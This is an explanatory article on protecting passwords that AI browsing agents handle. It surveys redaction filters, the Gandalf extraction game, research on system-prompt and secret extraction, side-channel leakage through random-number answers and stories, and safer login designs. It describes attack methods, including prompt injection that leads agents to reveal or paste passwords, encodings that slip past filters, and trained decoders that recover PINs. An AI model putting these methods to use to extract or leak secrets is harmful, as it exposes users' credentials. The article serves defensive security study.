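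Pattern detection looks for text in the typical format of a secret, without needing a copy of the secret itself. DataRobot's *log_redaction*, a small program for agents' tool logs, uses a list of such patterns to replace every "secret-shaped" string. This works well for API keys because many of them begin with a fixed prefix. Chen and colleagues searched for the prefixes `sk-` (OpenAI's keys), `AKIA` (many of Amazon's) and `ghp_` (some of GitHub's).

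A password that a person chose has no identifying prefix. `Tram"7 quay` consists of two ordinary words, a digit, a space and a quotation mark, and could be part of an ordinary sentence. GitHub's *Secrets reference* lists formats for access tokens, database connection strings and several kinds of Azure key, but not for ordinary website passwords.

A pattern can instead use the surrounding words, for example by hiding whatever follows "Password:". This would catch the third line of Ines's request but miss `typed: Tram"7 quay`, which doesn't contain that word. If the pattern stopped at the first space, it would also turn the line in her request into `Password: [PASSWORD] quay`, leaving part of the password visible. Kenney and colleagues recommend blocking credential patterns as early as the chat input, but acknowledge that pattern-based detection can miss unknown formats.

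For Ines, known-value matching is clearly better, provided that the harness can identify which part of her message is the password. The simplest way to ensure this is to give the password its own input field. The harness should also register the password separately from the username. If it registered her whole three-line message as one secret, a filter would look for all three lines together and miss the password when it appeared alone. GitHub warns developers about a similar mistake, storing several values in one structured secret. A Datadog rule flags code that splits up such a secret, because GitHub's filter doesn't recognise the parts.

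A drawback of known-value matching is that the filter needs a readable copy of the password. The harness can keep this copy in working memory and discard it when the run ends, but then the filter has no password to search for in later runs. Similarly, GitHub explains that its filter can redact only the secrets used in the current job. If the agent saved Ines's password in a memory note this month, the harness would load the note next month without detecting the password.

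### Testing a filter on Ines's password

The simplest known-value filter searches for the eleven characters exactly as Ines typed them. The table compares how well this filter and a better one, which also searches for the usual encodings, would handle the forms the password takes during an ordinary errand.

| Form | Text | Simple filter | Filter with encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | `Tram"7 quay` | Found | Found |
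| JSON | `Tram\"7 quay` | Missed | Found |
| JSON inside JSON | `Tram\\\"7 quay` | Missed | Found |
| Submitted form | `Tram%227+quay` | Missed | Found |
| Web address | `Tram%227%20quay` | Missed | Found |
| Two chunks | `Tram"7 q` and `uay` | Missed | Missed |

None of these cases involves an attack on the filter. The developer can make the filter also search for encoded forms of the password, as GitHub does with common encodings such as Base64. But GitHub still warns that redaction "is not guaranteed", because a program can transform a secret in many other ways.

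Where possible, the harness should filter text before converting it to JSON, while the password is still in its raw form and even the simple filter finds it. This doesn't work for text that arrives already encoded, such as a record of the browser's traffic.

Using a password made only of letters and digits would also help. Those characters stay the same in both JSON and web addresses, so the password would have the same form in the first five rows of the table. It would need to be slightly longer to be equally hard to guess. A random password of 20 letters and digits has about as many possibilities as one of 18 characters that can also include symbols and spaces.

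### Passwords split across chunks

The last row of the table needs a different solution. Many services send a model's reply in small chunks, so that the user can start reading before the reply is complete. Suppose the reply arrives like this:

```
chunk 1:  I typed Tram"7 q
chunk 2:  uay and signed in.
```

Neither chunk contains the whole password, so a filter that checks each one separately lets both through, and Ines's screen shows the complete password.

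The harness can prevent this by holding back the end of the text until more arrives. If the longest form of the password has *L* characters, the harness has to hold back the last *L* − 1, because a match of *L* characters would be complete and would already have triggered the filter.

The longest form in the table, `Tram%227%20quay`, has 15 characters, so the harness holds back the last 14. The first chunk has 16 characters, so the harness shows only "I" and the space after it. When the second chunk arrives, the harness joins it to the held text, finds the password and shows `I typed [PASSWORD] and signed in.` It releases any remaining text when the reply ends. The filter delays the text by a fraction of a second.

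This works for chunks of a single text, but a password can also be split across two log entries. Joining every pair of entries would be slow and would produce false matches. Bug0's *Playwright MCP and CLI now redact secrets from console logs* notes that text matching may miss secrets split across log lines. Text filters also can't read screenshots. Browser Use, which makes software for running web agents, advises developers in its documentation to turn off the model's vision when a task involves sensitive data.

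### Short passwords and false matches

The shorter a password is, the more often a filter will find it by accident. Suppose Ines's library used a four-digit PIN, and a page listed 100 books, each with a 14-digit barcode. Every barcode has 11 places where a four-digit number could begin, so the page has 1,100. If the digits were random, the chance of at least one accidental match would be about

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

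Redacting other text that happens to match the password would be a minor nuisance in a log, but it could make the task fail if the redacted text goes back to the model. For example, the agent can't renew a book whose barcode reads `3141[PASSWORD]592653`.

A password that is a common word causes the same problem. If her password were `tram`, the filter would hide that word in every timetable the agent read, and anyone who saw "the number 7 [PASSWORD] stops outside the library" could guess the password.

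A developer could have the filter ignore secrets below a certain length, but that would leave the weakest passwords unprotected. Requiring a longer password is better where the site permits one, because an accidental match for all eleven characters of `Tram"7 quay` is extremely unlikely.

### Filtering before text is stored or returned

A filter that cleans only the final reply leaves the password in the trace, the action log and the context window. The harness has to apply it before it saves anything and before it sends anything back to the model. But the browser still has to receive the real password, so the order matters:

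```
result = run(action)              real password goes to the browser
save to log:      mask(action), mask(result)
add to context:   mask(action), mask(result)
```

Without masking, the ten-request errand sends the password to the model 26 times. If the harness masks the model's `type` action and the report on it, the total falls to 10, because only the copy in Ines's message remains in each request. If the harness also masks her message after the login, the provider still receives 2 copies, because the model needs the password only in the first two requests.

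Masking the record of an action is too late if the action itself sends the password to someone. The harness would have to check a web search or a message to another agent for the password before carrying it out. It should allow the password only in a `type` action for the real password field, and only after checking the address of the page.

Masking the password in the context may lead the model to type `[PASSWORD]` into the login form if the library later logs the agent out. The harness could treat this mark as a placeholder and replace it with the real password.

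Tools for agents often fail to block some of the routes by which text returns to the model. On GitHub, fredluz, in *[Security] Sensitive values leaked into stdout and model transcripts*, reported several such routes in a browser tool called Browse. Its `type` command repeated everything the agent had typed, and other commands repeated the values of cookies and request headers. Its `forms` command, which lists the fields on a page, also returned the contents of filled-in password fields. Even an agent that obeyed an instruction not to repeat the password would therefore have it in its context after checking the form. The report proposes masking such values by default and never returning the contents of a password field, which would remove these copies without any text matching.

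Playwright, Microsoft's widely used software for controlling browsers, had a narrower gap. Developers could give it a list of secrets to remove from the results it returned to the model. But according to Bug0, which sells software testing based on Playwright, the filter didn't cover the browser's console, where web pages write technical messages. If a page wrote the password there, the model could read it. Microsoft extended the filter to console logs in June 2026. Bug0 says that Playwright's traces and recordings of network traffic can still contain login data, and that Microsoft's documentation describes the filter as a convenience, not a security guarantee.

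### Gandalf and the cost of layered defences

The filters described so far only have to stop accidental leaks. The online game *Gandalf* tests defences against deliberate attempts to get a password. A language model has the password in its system message, and the player has to make the model reveal it. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) analysed 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players of a version that ran in October and November 2024. The researchers work for Lakera, the security company that runs the game.

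The game randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4). Its defences included a long instruction describing what the model must not do, a search for certain strings in the player's message or the model's answer, and a second call to the model that judged whether the player was behaving maliciously. The last level combined all three and blocked an answer if either the string search or the second call flagged a problem.

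Every player who attempted the last level had already beaten the three defences separately, but only 2.9% to 6.4% of them beat it, depending on the task the model had been given. Combining the defences worked because they caught different attacks. When the researchers sent the final prompt of each game through all three, only 14.5% of the attacks failed against every defence.

This protection makes the model less helpful to ordinary users. The long instruction shortened the model's answers to harmless requests and changed their content, even when the model didn't refuse, so counting refusals would miss this effect. The researchers also wrote 60 legitimate requests that resembled attacks, and most defences did much worse on these than on everyday requests. A library's help desk would receive many such messages, because people often write to it about forgotten passwords.

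Pfister and colleagues combine both sides in one score,

*V* = (1 − *λ*)*Q* + *λR*

where *Q* is the share of attackers who fail, *R* is the share of legitimate users' sessions without a blocked request, and *λ* is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how much the developer cares about usability. Take two invented defences. A strict one stops 95% of attackers and leaves 70% of ordinary sessions undisturbed, while a mild one stops 85% and leaves 95% undisturbed. The strict defence has the higher score only if *λ* is below about 0.29.

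False alarms add up quickly for an agent because it takes many steps. If three checks each mistakenly block 2% of harmless steps, independently of one another, the chance that a ten-step errand finishes without a false alarm is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so nearly half of Ines's errands would be interrupted.

The researchers also tried ending a session after several suspicious requests. With a limit of three, the combined defence stopped 75% of the attacks that had passed all the separate checks. This rule would be riskier for a web agent, because the suspicious text may come from a page rather than the user. Anyone able to post on the library's site could end Ines's errand by leaving three suspicious comments.

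The models in the study are now old, and GPT-5 Mini's scores of 98% to 99% on the Gandalf Password test suggest that instructions alone now stop many attacks of this kind. The findings on disruption to ordinary use may hold up better, since a check that reacts to the word "password" will interrupt harmless conversations with any model. Pfister and colleagues warn against ranking the three types of defence by their results, because they put more work into some than others.

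### Output filters against deliberate extraction

An attacker can also try to obtain the secret in a form that the filter doesn't recognise. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, studied this for system prompts, which many companies wanted to keep secret. Without a filter, they recovered at least 90% of the text of most prompts from each of the 11 models they tested. For GPT-4, they succeeded with 86% of prompts. Instructions didn't prevent this in commercial products. The researchers obtained Bing Chat's rules even though Microsoft had told it not to discuss them.

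Zhang and colleagues then added a filter that returned an empty answer if the model's output shared any sequence of five words or word pieces with the prompt. The success rate of the original attack fell to zero on the three models for which they report results, including GPT-4. They also tested attacks that asked the model to alter the text in ways that could be reversed afterwards. The filter still stopped almost every attempt against Alpaca-7B, a small model that was bad at following such requests, but about 35% of attempts succeeded against the larger Vicuna-33B, and 68% to 80% against the still larger Llama-2-70B. They concluded that filters would become less effective as models became more capable.

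Models have since become better at altering text and at refusing to alter it for an attacker, but research on system prompts remains pessimistic. *PSM* (2025), which describes a method for automatically writing protective text to add to a prompt, says existing defences are often ad hoc. *Just Ask* (2026) concludes from experiments with coding agents that keeping prompts secret "is not achievable with current technology".

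That conclusion is hard to compare with the near-perfect scores for passwords, which should be easier to protect than system prompts. A password is short and the model has few legitimate reasons to mention it, whereas a system prompt is long and affects most of what the model writes. An attacker also usually needs every character of a password, but can learn nearly everything from nine-tenths of a system prompt. Even so, a score of 99% doesn't guarantee that a password stays secret, because an attacker can try many times.

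The five-word filter also wouldn't suit Ines, because her password has only two words and might never trigger it. A password filter has to match the entire secret, which makes it easier to evade than a filter that reacts to any fragment of a long text.

### Accidental and deliberate disclosures

The table gives a rough assessment of what a no-echo instruction and a good known-value filter would each do for Ines. A good filter here means one that covers common encodings and checks all text before the harness stores it, sends it or shows it to anyone.

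| Disclosure | No-echo instruction | Known-value filter |
|---|---|---|
| Model mentions the password in a reply, file or memory note | Probably reduces it | Stops most cases |
| Model repeats the password in its reasoning | Unreliable | Stops most cases |
| Tool report or error message contains the password | No effect | Stops most cases |
| Screenshot shows the password | No effect | No effect |
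| Planted text asks for the password as it is | Reduces it | Stops most cases |
| Planted text asks for an altered version | Reduces it | Unreliable |
| Model describes the password without writing it | Reduces it | No effect |
| Model types the password into a fake login page | Little effect | No effect, unless the harness also checks the address |

The filter works best against accidental leaks, because ordinary software encodes a password in a few predictable ways that a developer can prepare for. An attacker can keep looking for a form that the developer forgot, and then the outcome depends on whether the model refuses to repeat the password. The instruction takes little effort to add and covers some cases that the filter can't, so it makes sense to use both. Neither protects the password from a convincing copy of the library's login page, because the agent would mistake it for the real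 page and enter the password as Ines asked.

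## What a model's other answers reveal about a secret

Even a filter that catches every copy of Ines's password can let information about it through. While the password is in the context window, it can slightly affect answers that don't mention it, such as a list of random numbers or a story.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software uses these probabilities to pick one at random. The probabilities depend on everything in the context window, so if Ines had chosen a different password, they would be slightly different even in a reply about the library's opening hours. Most of these differences are too small to change the reply, but over many replies they can change how often the model writes one thing instead of another. Someone who knows how the model usually answers can infer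 the secret from those frequencies. Researchers have recovered short numbers this way, but not passwords.

### Adding up small differences

Suppose the library uses four-digit PINs, and an observer wants to know whether Ines's is 4071 or 9326. The observer has a copy of the model and has seen one of its answers, a list of random numbers. They put 4071 in the prompt and use the model to calculate the probability of that exact list, then do the same with 9326. This method is called log-likelihood scoring because it adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying many tiny numbers.

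Suppose the list is 1.22 times as likely if the PIN is 4071 as if it is 9326. The natural logarithm of 1.22 is about 0.2, so this answer provides about 0.2 nats of evidence for 4071, where a nat is the unit of evidence on a natural-log scale. That is very weak evidence, but evidence from independent answers adds up, so 20 such answers provide about 4 nats. Since e⁴ ≈ 55, the odds are then about 55 to 1 for 4071 if both PINs were equally likely at the start.

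Picking one PIN out of 10,000 takes more evidence. If 4071 led each of the other 9,999 PINs by 4 nats, it would still have only about a 0.5% chance of being correct. To reach even odds, it would need a lead of ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats, which takes 46 answers at 0.2 nats each. Real answers are less regular than those in this invented example, and some favour the wrong PIN.

### Recovering PINs with a copy of the model

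*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Qwen3-8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers put a four-digit PIN in the system message, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for ten random even numbers between 0 and 9999.

In the easier test, the observer had to decide which of four known PINs was in the prompt, or whether there was none. Using a single list, the observer was right in 193 of 250 trials (77.2%, compared with 20% by chance). The model rarely copied the PIN, and three of the four PINs were odd, so they didn't belong in a list of even numbers. Accuracy stayed above 73% when the researchers discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit.

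The harder test allowed all 10,000 PINs. With about 20 filtered lists for each secret, the method ranked the correct PIN first for 24 of 50 secrets, in the top five for 36 and in the top ten for 42. The top-five and top-ten results matter because a login page usually allows several attempts.

The results were weaker for other models. The method recovered one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B. The observer also needs the model that produced the lists, since Phi and OLMo were much worse than Qwen at scoring Qwen's lists.

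### Recovering numbers from answers alone

Outsiders can't run these calculations on a commercial model whose weights are secret. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works without the weights. The attacker writes prompts containing made-up secrets, collects the model's answers through its public interface, and trains a small language model to predict the secret from an answer. The attacker can then use the small model to predict secrets from the answers of someone else's assistant, if that assistant runs on the same commercial model.

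The researchers gave a secret number to eight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and told them to protect it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret, but they answered harmless requests, such as one for 20 random numbers of the same length as the secret. For each model and length, the researchers drew 1,000 secrets and tested the decoders on 100 of them.

| Length of secret | Possible values | Best result |
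|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 10 | Always correct for six of the eight models |
| 2 digits | 100 | Always correct for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 4 digits | 10,000 | Whole number correct in 82% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 8 digits | 100 million | 41% of digits correct for Gemini 3.1 Pro (10% by chance) |

Each result comes from the request and decoder that worked best. For two-digit secrets, the decoder's training data included every tested value, and a real attacker's could too. For four-digit secrets, it included only 5 of the 98 tested values, so the decoder must have learned something more general.

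The 82% figure depended on follow-up requests. The attacker asked for 100 random four-digit numbers, guessed the secret's first digit from the answer, asked for 100 numbers starting with that digit, and continued in the same way. Without follow-ups, the attack recovered 44% of Opus 4.6's secrets. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, follow-ups lowered recovery from 44% to 23%.

For eight-digit secrets, the best attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro always got the first digit right but did much worse on later ones. On average, it got 41% of the digits right. If errors in different positions were independent, an attacker would get all eight right less than once in 1,000 attempts.

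Fairoze and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast as resistant because recovery never exceeded chance for secrets of four or more digits. But they report more than 30% accuracy on the first digit of eight-digit secrets for every model except GPT-5.4 nano, so Grok 4.1 Fast seems to have leaked a little even at that length.

In a separate experiment, an attacker used prompt injection against a personal assistant whose files contained a nine-digit US Social Security number. The attacker recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the attacker was deliberately extracting the number, these results don't show how much ordinary answers reveal. Opus 4.6 wrote the number openly in 69 of its 70 trials, which an output filter might have caught.

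### How avoiding a number gives it away

Fairoze and colleagues explain the leakage in ordinary answers by what they call suppression. A model that has to protect a number avoids writing it even where it would be harmless, and its absence gives it away. They measure this as

suppression = 1 − (rate at which the model writes the secret) / (rate expected by chance)

A score of 1 means that the model never writes the secret, and 0 means that it writes it as often as chance would.

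Suppose the secret is 42, and the model never writes it but is equally likely to write any other number from 00 to 99. After ten lists of 20 numbers, about 13 of the other 99 numbers would also be missing by chance. After 50 lists, 42 would almost certainly be the only one missing. Real models write some numbers more often than others, so an attacker has to learn how often a model normally writes each number before they can tell which one it is avoiding.

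To test the explanation, the researchers put several numbers of the same length in the context and told the model to protect one. With four of six models, the decoder recovered the protected number far more often than chance, but it never did so for the others. Models that suppressed more also tended to leak more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models, but this mostly reflects the gap between the leaky and resistant models. Opus 4.6 suppressed slightly less than GPT-5.4 (0.63 compared with 0.69) but leaked more.

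The attacker could guess the first digit from a list of 100 four-digit numbers. Missing numbers can't fully explain this, because any particular number has only about a 1% chance of appearing in such a list, so its absence means almost nothing. The model must have changed how often it wrote a larger group of numbers, perhaps all those with the same first digit.

The wording of a model's answers can also reveal information about a secret. Fairoze and colleagues gave models 178 requests that real people had sent to a chatbot, then deleted every digit from the answers. They could still identify a one-digit secret in 61% of cases for Opus 4.6, compared with 10% by chance. It is unclear how far this extends to longer secrets, because answers to open-ended requests revealed nothing measurable about two-digit ones.

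Although the model avoids writing a secret, the secret remains in its internal calculations. Bhardwaj and colleagues could read the first digit of the PIN from Qwen3-8B's internal activity with 97.8% accuracy as the model began its list. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found that forbidden concepts were much easier to detect inside Llama-3.1-8B than concepts the prompt didn't involve. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that telling a model not to mention something can instead make it more likely to come up.

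### Secret words in stories

A model can reveal a secret word through the subject it chooses to write about. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. None of the stories contained the word, but when it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbed a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens.

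A second copy of the model then read two stories and had to choose the one written with a particular secret word. Opus 4.6 chose correctly 78% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 79%, compared with 50% by chance. Without any options to choose from, Opus named the word within 20 guesses for 14 of 30 stories.

A secret can affect an answer only if the answer has some room to vary. Short jokes leaked nothing, partly because the models kept telling the same ones. Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. In the tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, lists of numbers from 1 to 10 also revealed nothing, because they were nearly the same whatever the PIN.

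The ordinary work emails a model writes may reveal something about a secret in its context. Fairoze and colleagues trained a classifier to judge, from texts Opus 4.6 wrote for a user, whether particular facts about that user had been in the model's context. The classifier detected 64% of the facts that were present, but also flagged about 32% of those that weren't. The test covered only one user profile, and the classifier judged only whether a given fact was present.

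Ines's password, `Tram"7 quay`, contains two meaningful words. If an agent had it in context and she asked for a bedtime story, the story might be more likely to feature a tram or a harbour. A reader would still have to guess the capital letter, the digit and the punctuation. A random string such as `x9(Lq` has no theme to leak, although its characters might affect other answers.

### Whether stricter instructions help

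The two studies of secret numbers seem to have conflicting results on secrecy instructions. A longer, more forceful instruction made secrets easier to recover in one study and harder in the other.

| | Fairoze and colleagues | Bhardwaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the stricter instruction | Accuracy rose from 5.4% to 64.3% | Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 44.0% |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-8B |
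| What the observer has | The model's answers | The answers, the model's weights and the prompt's wording |
| Secret | Two digits | One of four known PINs, or none |
| What accuracy measures | Share of digits correct | Share of lists matched to the right PIN or to none |
| Accuracy by chance | 10% | 20% |

The percentages measure different things, so the results can conflict only in direction. The most likely reason for the difference is what the instructions asked for. The long policy that Fairoze and colleagues used forbade the model from outputting the secret, transforming it or confirming a guess. A model can obey that policy by avoiding the secret number, but avoiding it reveals it. Bhardwaj and colleagues told Qwen3-8B not to let the password affect its numbers (60.0% accuracy), to act as if there were no password (50.4%), or to expect an audit for leakage (44.0%). A model that perfectly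 followed either of the first two instructions would reveal nothing, but Qwen3-8B followed them only partly.

The low starting point of 5.4% is also doubtful. Fairoze and colleagues trained their decoder on answers given under a medium-length instruction and didn't retrain it for the other instructions. It did worse than chance under a one-line instruction, so it may have relied on a pattern that didn't hold for those answers. The rise from 43.3% under the medium instruction to 64.3% under the long policy is better evidence, because the decoder improved despite the unfamiliar wording. But these figures come from only ten secrets. Accuracy rose similarly for GPT-5.4 but stayed between 66% and 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro under every instruction.

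The choice of measure can reverse the result of a single experiment. When Holtzman and West told models to avoid anything associated with the secret word, readers named the word in 2 of 210 trials, down from 45. But in the test with two stories, the reader chose the wrong story 75% of the time for Opus 4.6, because the model had avoided the secret so thoroughly that its story looked less related to the word than a story written with a different secret. Anyone who knew this could reverse the reader's choice and be right 75% of the time, almost as often as before the instruction.

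None of these studies tested both kinds of instruction on the same model with the same observer, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. The findings are a reason to keep an instruction not to echo the password short, but not to omit it, because an echo reveals the whole password at once, while these attacks need many answers to recover a few digits.

### PINs compared with passwords

An attacker needs log₂ *N* bits of information to identify a secret with *N* equally likely values.

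| Secret | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | 10⁴ | 13 |
| Eight random digits | 10⁸ | 27 |
| Two common words, a digit and a punctuation mark | 10,000² × 10 × 32 | 35 |
| 12 random printable characters | 95¹² | 79 |

The third row is a rough estimate for `Tram"7 quay`. It assumes that an attacker knows the pattern and that both words are on a list of 10,000. If all eleven characters were random, the password would have about 72 bits.

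A random 12-character password has about 5 × 10¹⁹ times as many possible values as a PIN, so an attacker couldn't score each one. The evidence needed grows much more slowly. If each answer still supplied 0.2 nats, identifying the password would take about 273 answers, compared with 46 for a PIN. Working out one character at a time would avoid scoring every possible password, but in the experiments, recovering digits one by one became much harder as the secrets got longer, and a printable character has 95 possible values instead of ten.

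Neither study of secret numbers tested passwords that mix letters, digits and symbols. Requests for random numbers of the same length as the secret revealed the most. The closest equivalent for a password would be a request for random passwords, which an agent renewing library books has no reason to fulfil.

The attack on commercial models works only if the attacker knows the secret's length and which model is in use, and if the prompt singles out the secret as something to protect. Training the decoder for the four-digit attack on Opus 4.6 took 200,000 requests and cost about $5,000. Training one for eight digits is estimated to take 400,000 requests and cost about $18,000. The attacker pays this only once, because the decoder can then be used against anyone whose assistant runs on that model.

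The attack may also be less effective when the context contains other numbers. With other four-digit numbers present, the decoders recovered only about 0.3% to 2% of protected numbers from Opus 4.6 and 1% to 2% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, still far above the 0.01% expected by chance. The researchers also sampled and split the data differently in this test, so the extra numbers may not account for the whole drop.

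During Ines's errand, an outsider would see few of the agent's answers and couldn't choose what it was asked. The experiments are closer to the case of a personal assistant that keeps a door code in its memory and answers emails from strangers for months. An attacker could have many chances to ask it for random numbers.

### Possible defences

An output filter doesn't help here, because the answers contain no copy of the secret. One alternative is to make the model's choice of numbers more random. Bhardwaj and colleagues added random noise to the scores from which Qwen3-8B calculates the probabilities of 22 number tokens. Their method recovered four of six PINs without noise, one with moderate noise, and none with strong noise.

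This doesn't establish that the defence works. Six PINs is a very small sample, and the runs with noise used a more compressed version of the model than the run without it, which might have affected recovery. The noise made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but even a small disturbance could matter when an agent has to copy a due date or the amount of a fine.

*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that mathematically limits how much a secret can affect a model's output. For each token, the software runs the model once with the secret in its context and once without it. It then blends the two sets of probabilities so that the result stays within a fixed distance of the version without the secret. The researchers tested this by having a model rewrite court documents that contained personal details. An attacker who had to choose the right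 detail from five options succeeded in up to 63% of cases without protection and 26% to 29% with it, compared with 20% by chance. Removing the details before the rewriting worked about as well, with the attacker succeeding in 27% to 29% of cases.

The guarantee also weakens with every token the model writes. At the settings tested, its upper limit on the evidence from a whole document was 16 to 66 nats, and 9.2 nats can be enough to identify a PIN. An agent would have to switch the protection off to log in, because the text it types into the password field must depend on the password.

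Holtzman and West gave models a second word to focus on instead of the secret. With Llama 4 Maverick, the reader's accuracy for the real secret fell to 51%, about chance, but the second word leaked instead. This worked only partly for most other models and not at all for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Fixed replies are a simpler option for an agent with a narrow job, such as renewing library books. If the harness replaces the model's own report with "Both books renewed", the wording can't depend on the password. Keeping the password out of the model's context would protect every answer, including those that need to vary.

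### What network traffic reveals

Someone who can't read the answers may still learn something from the encrypted traffic. When a service sends a reply in chunks, encryption hides the text but not the size and timing of the chunks, so an internet provider or another person on the same Wi-Fi network can record them.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers on such recordings from 28 models to recognise questions about whether money laundering is legal. For 17 of the models, they projected that an observer could find a fifth of these conversations without a false alarm, even if other conversations outnumbered them 10,000 to one. The attack identifies a topic the observer has chosen in advance but doesn't recover passwords.

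Microsoft's public account of the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), reports that OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI have introduced protections. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each chunk, and Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own service too small to matter in practice. But *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that encrypted traffic can still reveal the type of request and which model is answering. An attacker who knows the model could use that to choose the right decoder.

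## Logging in without showing the model the password

Echoes, imperfect filters and lists of random numbers that reveal the password are a problem only because the password is in the model's context window. Software can log an agent in while keeping the password out of the context window, and the main designs differ in who or what enters it.

| Design | What the model reads | Who enters the password | Where it can fail |
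|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | A label for the password | The harness | Screenshots, or code that reads the real value |
| Password-manager autofill | The name of the login and the username | The password manager, after the user approves | Scripts on the page can read the filled field |
| User takeover | The page after login | The user | The user may trust a fake page |
| Vault | The name of a connection | Nobody, because the vault adds a credential to the request | The site may offer no such connection, or someone may set it up wrongly |

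None of these designs limits what the agent does after it has logged in.

### Placeholders

With a placeholder, the model writes a label and the harness types the real password. The package browser-use, which developers use to run web agents, works this way. A developer could store `Tram"7 quay` under the name `password` and restrict it to library.example. To fill in the field, the model writes:

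```
type_secret('password')
```

According to Browser Use, the model learns only the names of the secrets. Before typing a restricted secret, the software checks the address of the page or embedded frame that will receive the keystrokes. It gets this address from the browser, not from the page's own scripts, and types nothing if it can't tell which frame will receive the keystrokes.

The package can also produce one-time codes. The developer gives it the secret key that an authenticator app would use, and it types the current six-digit code without showing the key to the model. Ines no longer has to read out codes, but the harness then holds both authentication factors.

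A known-value filter removes passwords from text returned to the model. It looks for the password as typed, spelled backwards, and in common encodings, including JSON, URL encoding and Base64. It also checks the user's request, so it can remove a password pasted into the chat before the model reads the message, provided that the developer has registered that password. The filter removes secrets of up to three characters only where they stand alone. It removes longer secrets even inside other text, so filtering a four-digit PIN could corrupt a library barcode that contains the same digits.

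Browser Use warns that the package is not a sandbox, meaning that it doesn't wall the agent off from the secrets. The model works by writing Python code, and that code runs in the same process that holds the real values. The documentation lists several ways past the filter:

- A screenshot can show the password if the field displays it.
- Code can read the value back out of a filled field.
- Code can write the password to a file, which the filter doesn't check.
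- Anyone with the web address of a live view of the browser can watch the typing.

The filter would catch a value that code read back and printed unchanged, but would miss one that the code had first altered in an unexpected way. The placeholder therefore protects well against accidental copies, but much less against planted text that leads the model to write code to fetch the password. The code can also read any file the user can, so Browser Use advises developers to run untrusted tasks in a container or virtual machine.

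### The flaw in older versions of browser-use

A placeholder only controls what the model writes. The harness must also keep the real value out of what it sends back to the model. Aikido Intel's *browser-use is vulnerable to Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor* (2025) describes how browser-use versions 0.7.8 to 0.11.0 failed to do this. The software built a history of the agent's actions for the model but didn't filter it. If the result of an action contained a real password, as the line `typed: Tram"7 quay` does, so did the next message to the model.

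Aikido Intel adds that an attacker could have used a malicious prompt to make the agent perform actions that return secrets, but doesn't report that anyone did. It rated the risk medium. Version 0.11.1 fixed the flaw, and current versions use a new placeholder syntax. If the model uses the old syntax, the software reports an error and types nothing.

### One command for the whole login

A harness can take over more of the work than typing. agent-browser's *Security*, a documentation page for a command-line browser tool, describes a store of logins that the agent refers to by name:

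```
agent-browser auth login library
```

The tool opens the saved login page, finds the fields, fills them in and submits the form. If the agent is already on the right page, the tool can stay there. It then compares the page's protocol, host and port with the saved address before it enters anything, and again before each field. If the page replaces a field or moves the cursor elsewhere before entry, the command fails without submitting. Many of the models in CredLeakBench did not reliably make these checks, which ordinary software does.

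The tool encrypts the saved passwords, but unless the user supplies a key, it generates one and keeps it in the same folder tree. The file permissions keep out other users of the computer, but an agent that can run programs under Ines's account could probably read both the key and the passwords. Ines also has to save the login herself, because if she asked the agent to run the command that stores it, the password would be in the conversation.

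### Dummy passwords

Both tools put the real password in the web page, where a screenshot or a script can capture it. *Horcrux* (Li and Evans, 2017), an older password manager built as a Firefox add-on, avoids this. One part fills in a dummy username and password. A small, separate part intercepts the outgoing request before the browser encrypts it and replaces them with the real ones.

Gautam, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Passwords Are Meant to Be Secret*, moved the swap into the browser itself. Their password manager gives the browser the dummy, the real password and the address the password belongs to. The browser then searches the page's outgoing requests for the dummy and replaces it only if the request is going to that address. For Ines's login, the two versions might look like this:

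```
in the page:       password=x7Kp02mQ
in the request:    password=Tram%227+quay
```

The researchers had to modify Firefox because current browsers let extensions read the body of a request but not change it. They tested the modified browser on the 573 sites with login forms among the 1,000 most popular websites, and the method worked on 554 of them (97%). On the other sites, the password manager can go back to ordinary filling. Li and Evans estimated that Horcrux was compatible with over 98% of the login forms they found among the top million sites. The method fails on sites whose scripts process the password before sending it, because the scripts would process the dummy password instead.

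Li and Evans wanted to protect people from hostile scripts, as did Gautam and colleagues, who also considered malicious browser extensions. The design would also suit agents well, because a model that took a screenshot or read the field back would find only `x7Kp02mQ`, which is useless at any other address.

The real password could still leak if planted text got the agent to paste the dummy into a public comment on the library's own site. The comment would go to the permitted address, so a browser that replaced every occurrence of the dummy would publish the real password. Gautam and colleagues discuss this kind of attack, in which a site sends back what it has received. Li and Evans suggest restricting the swap to the original login destination and to fields with the expected name, which would keep the real password out of the comment.

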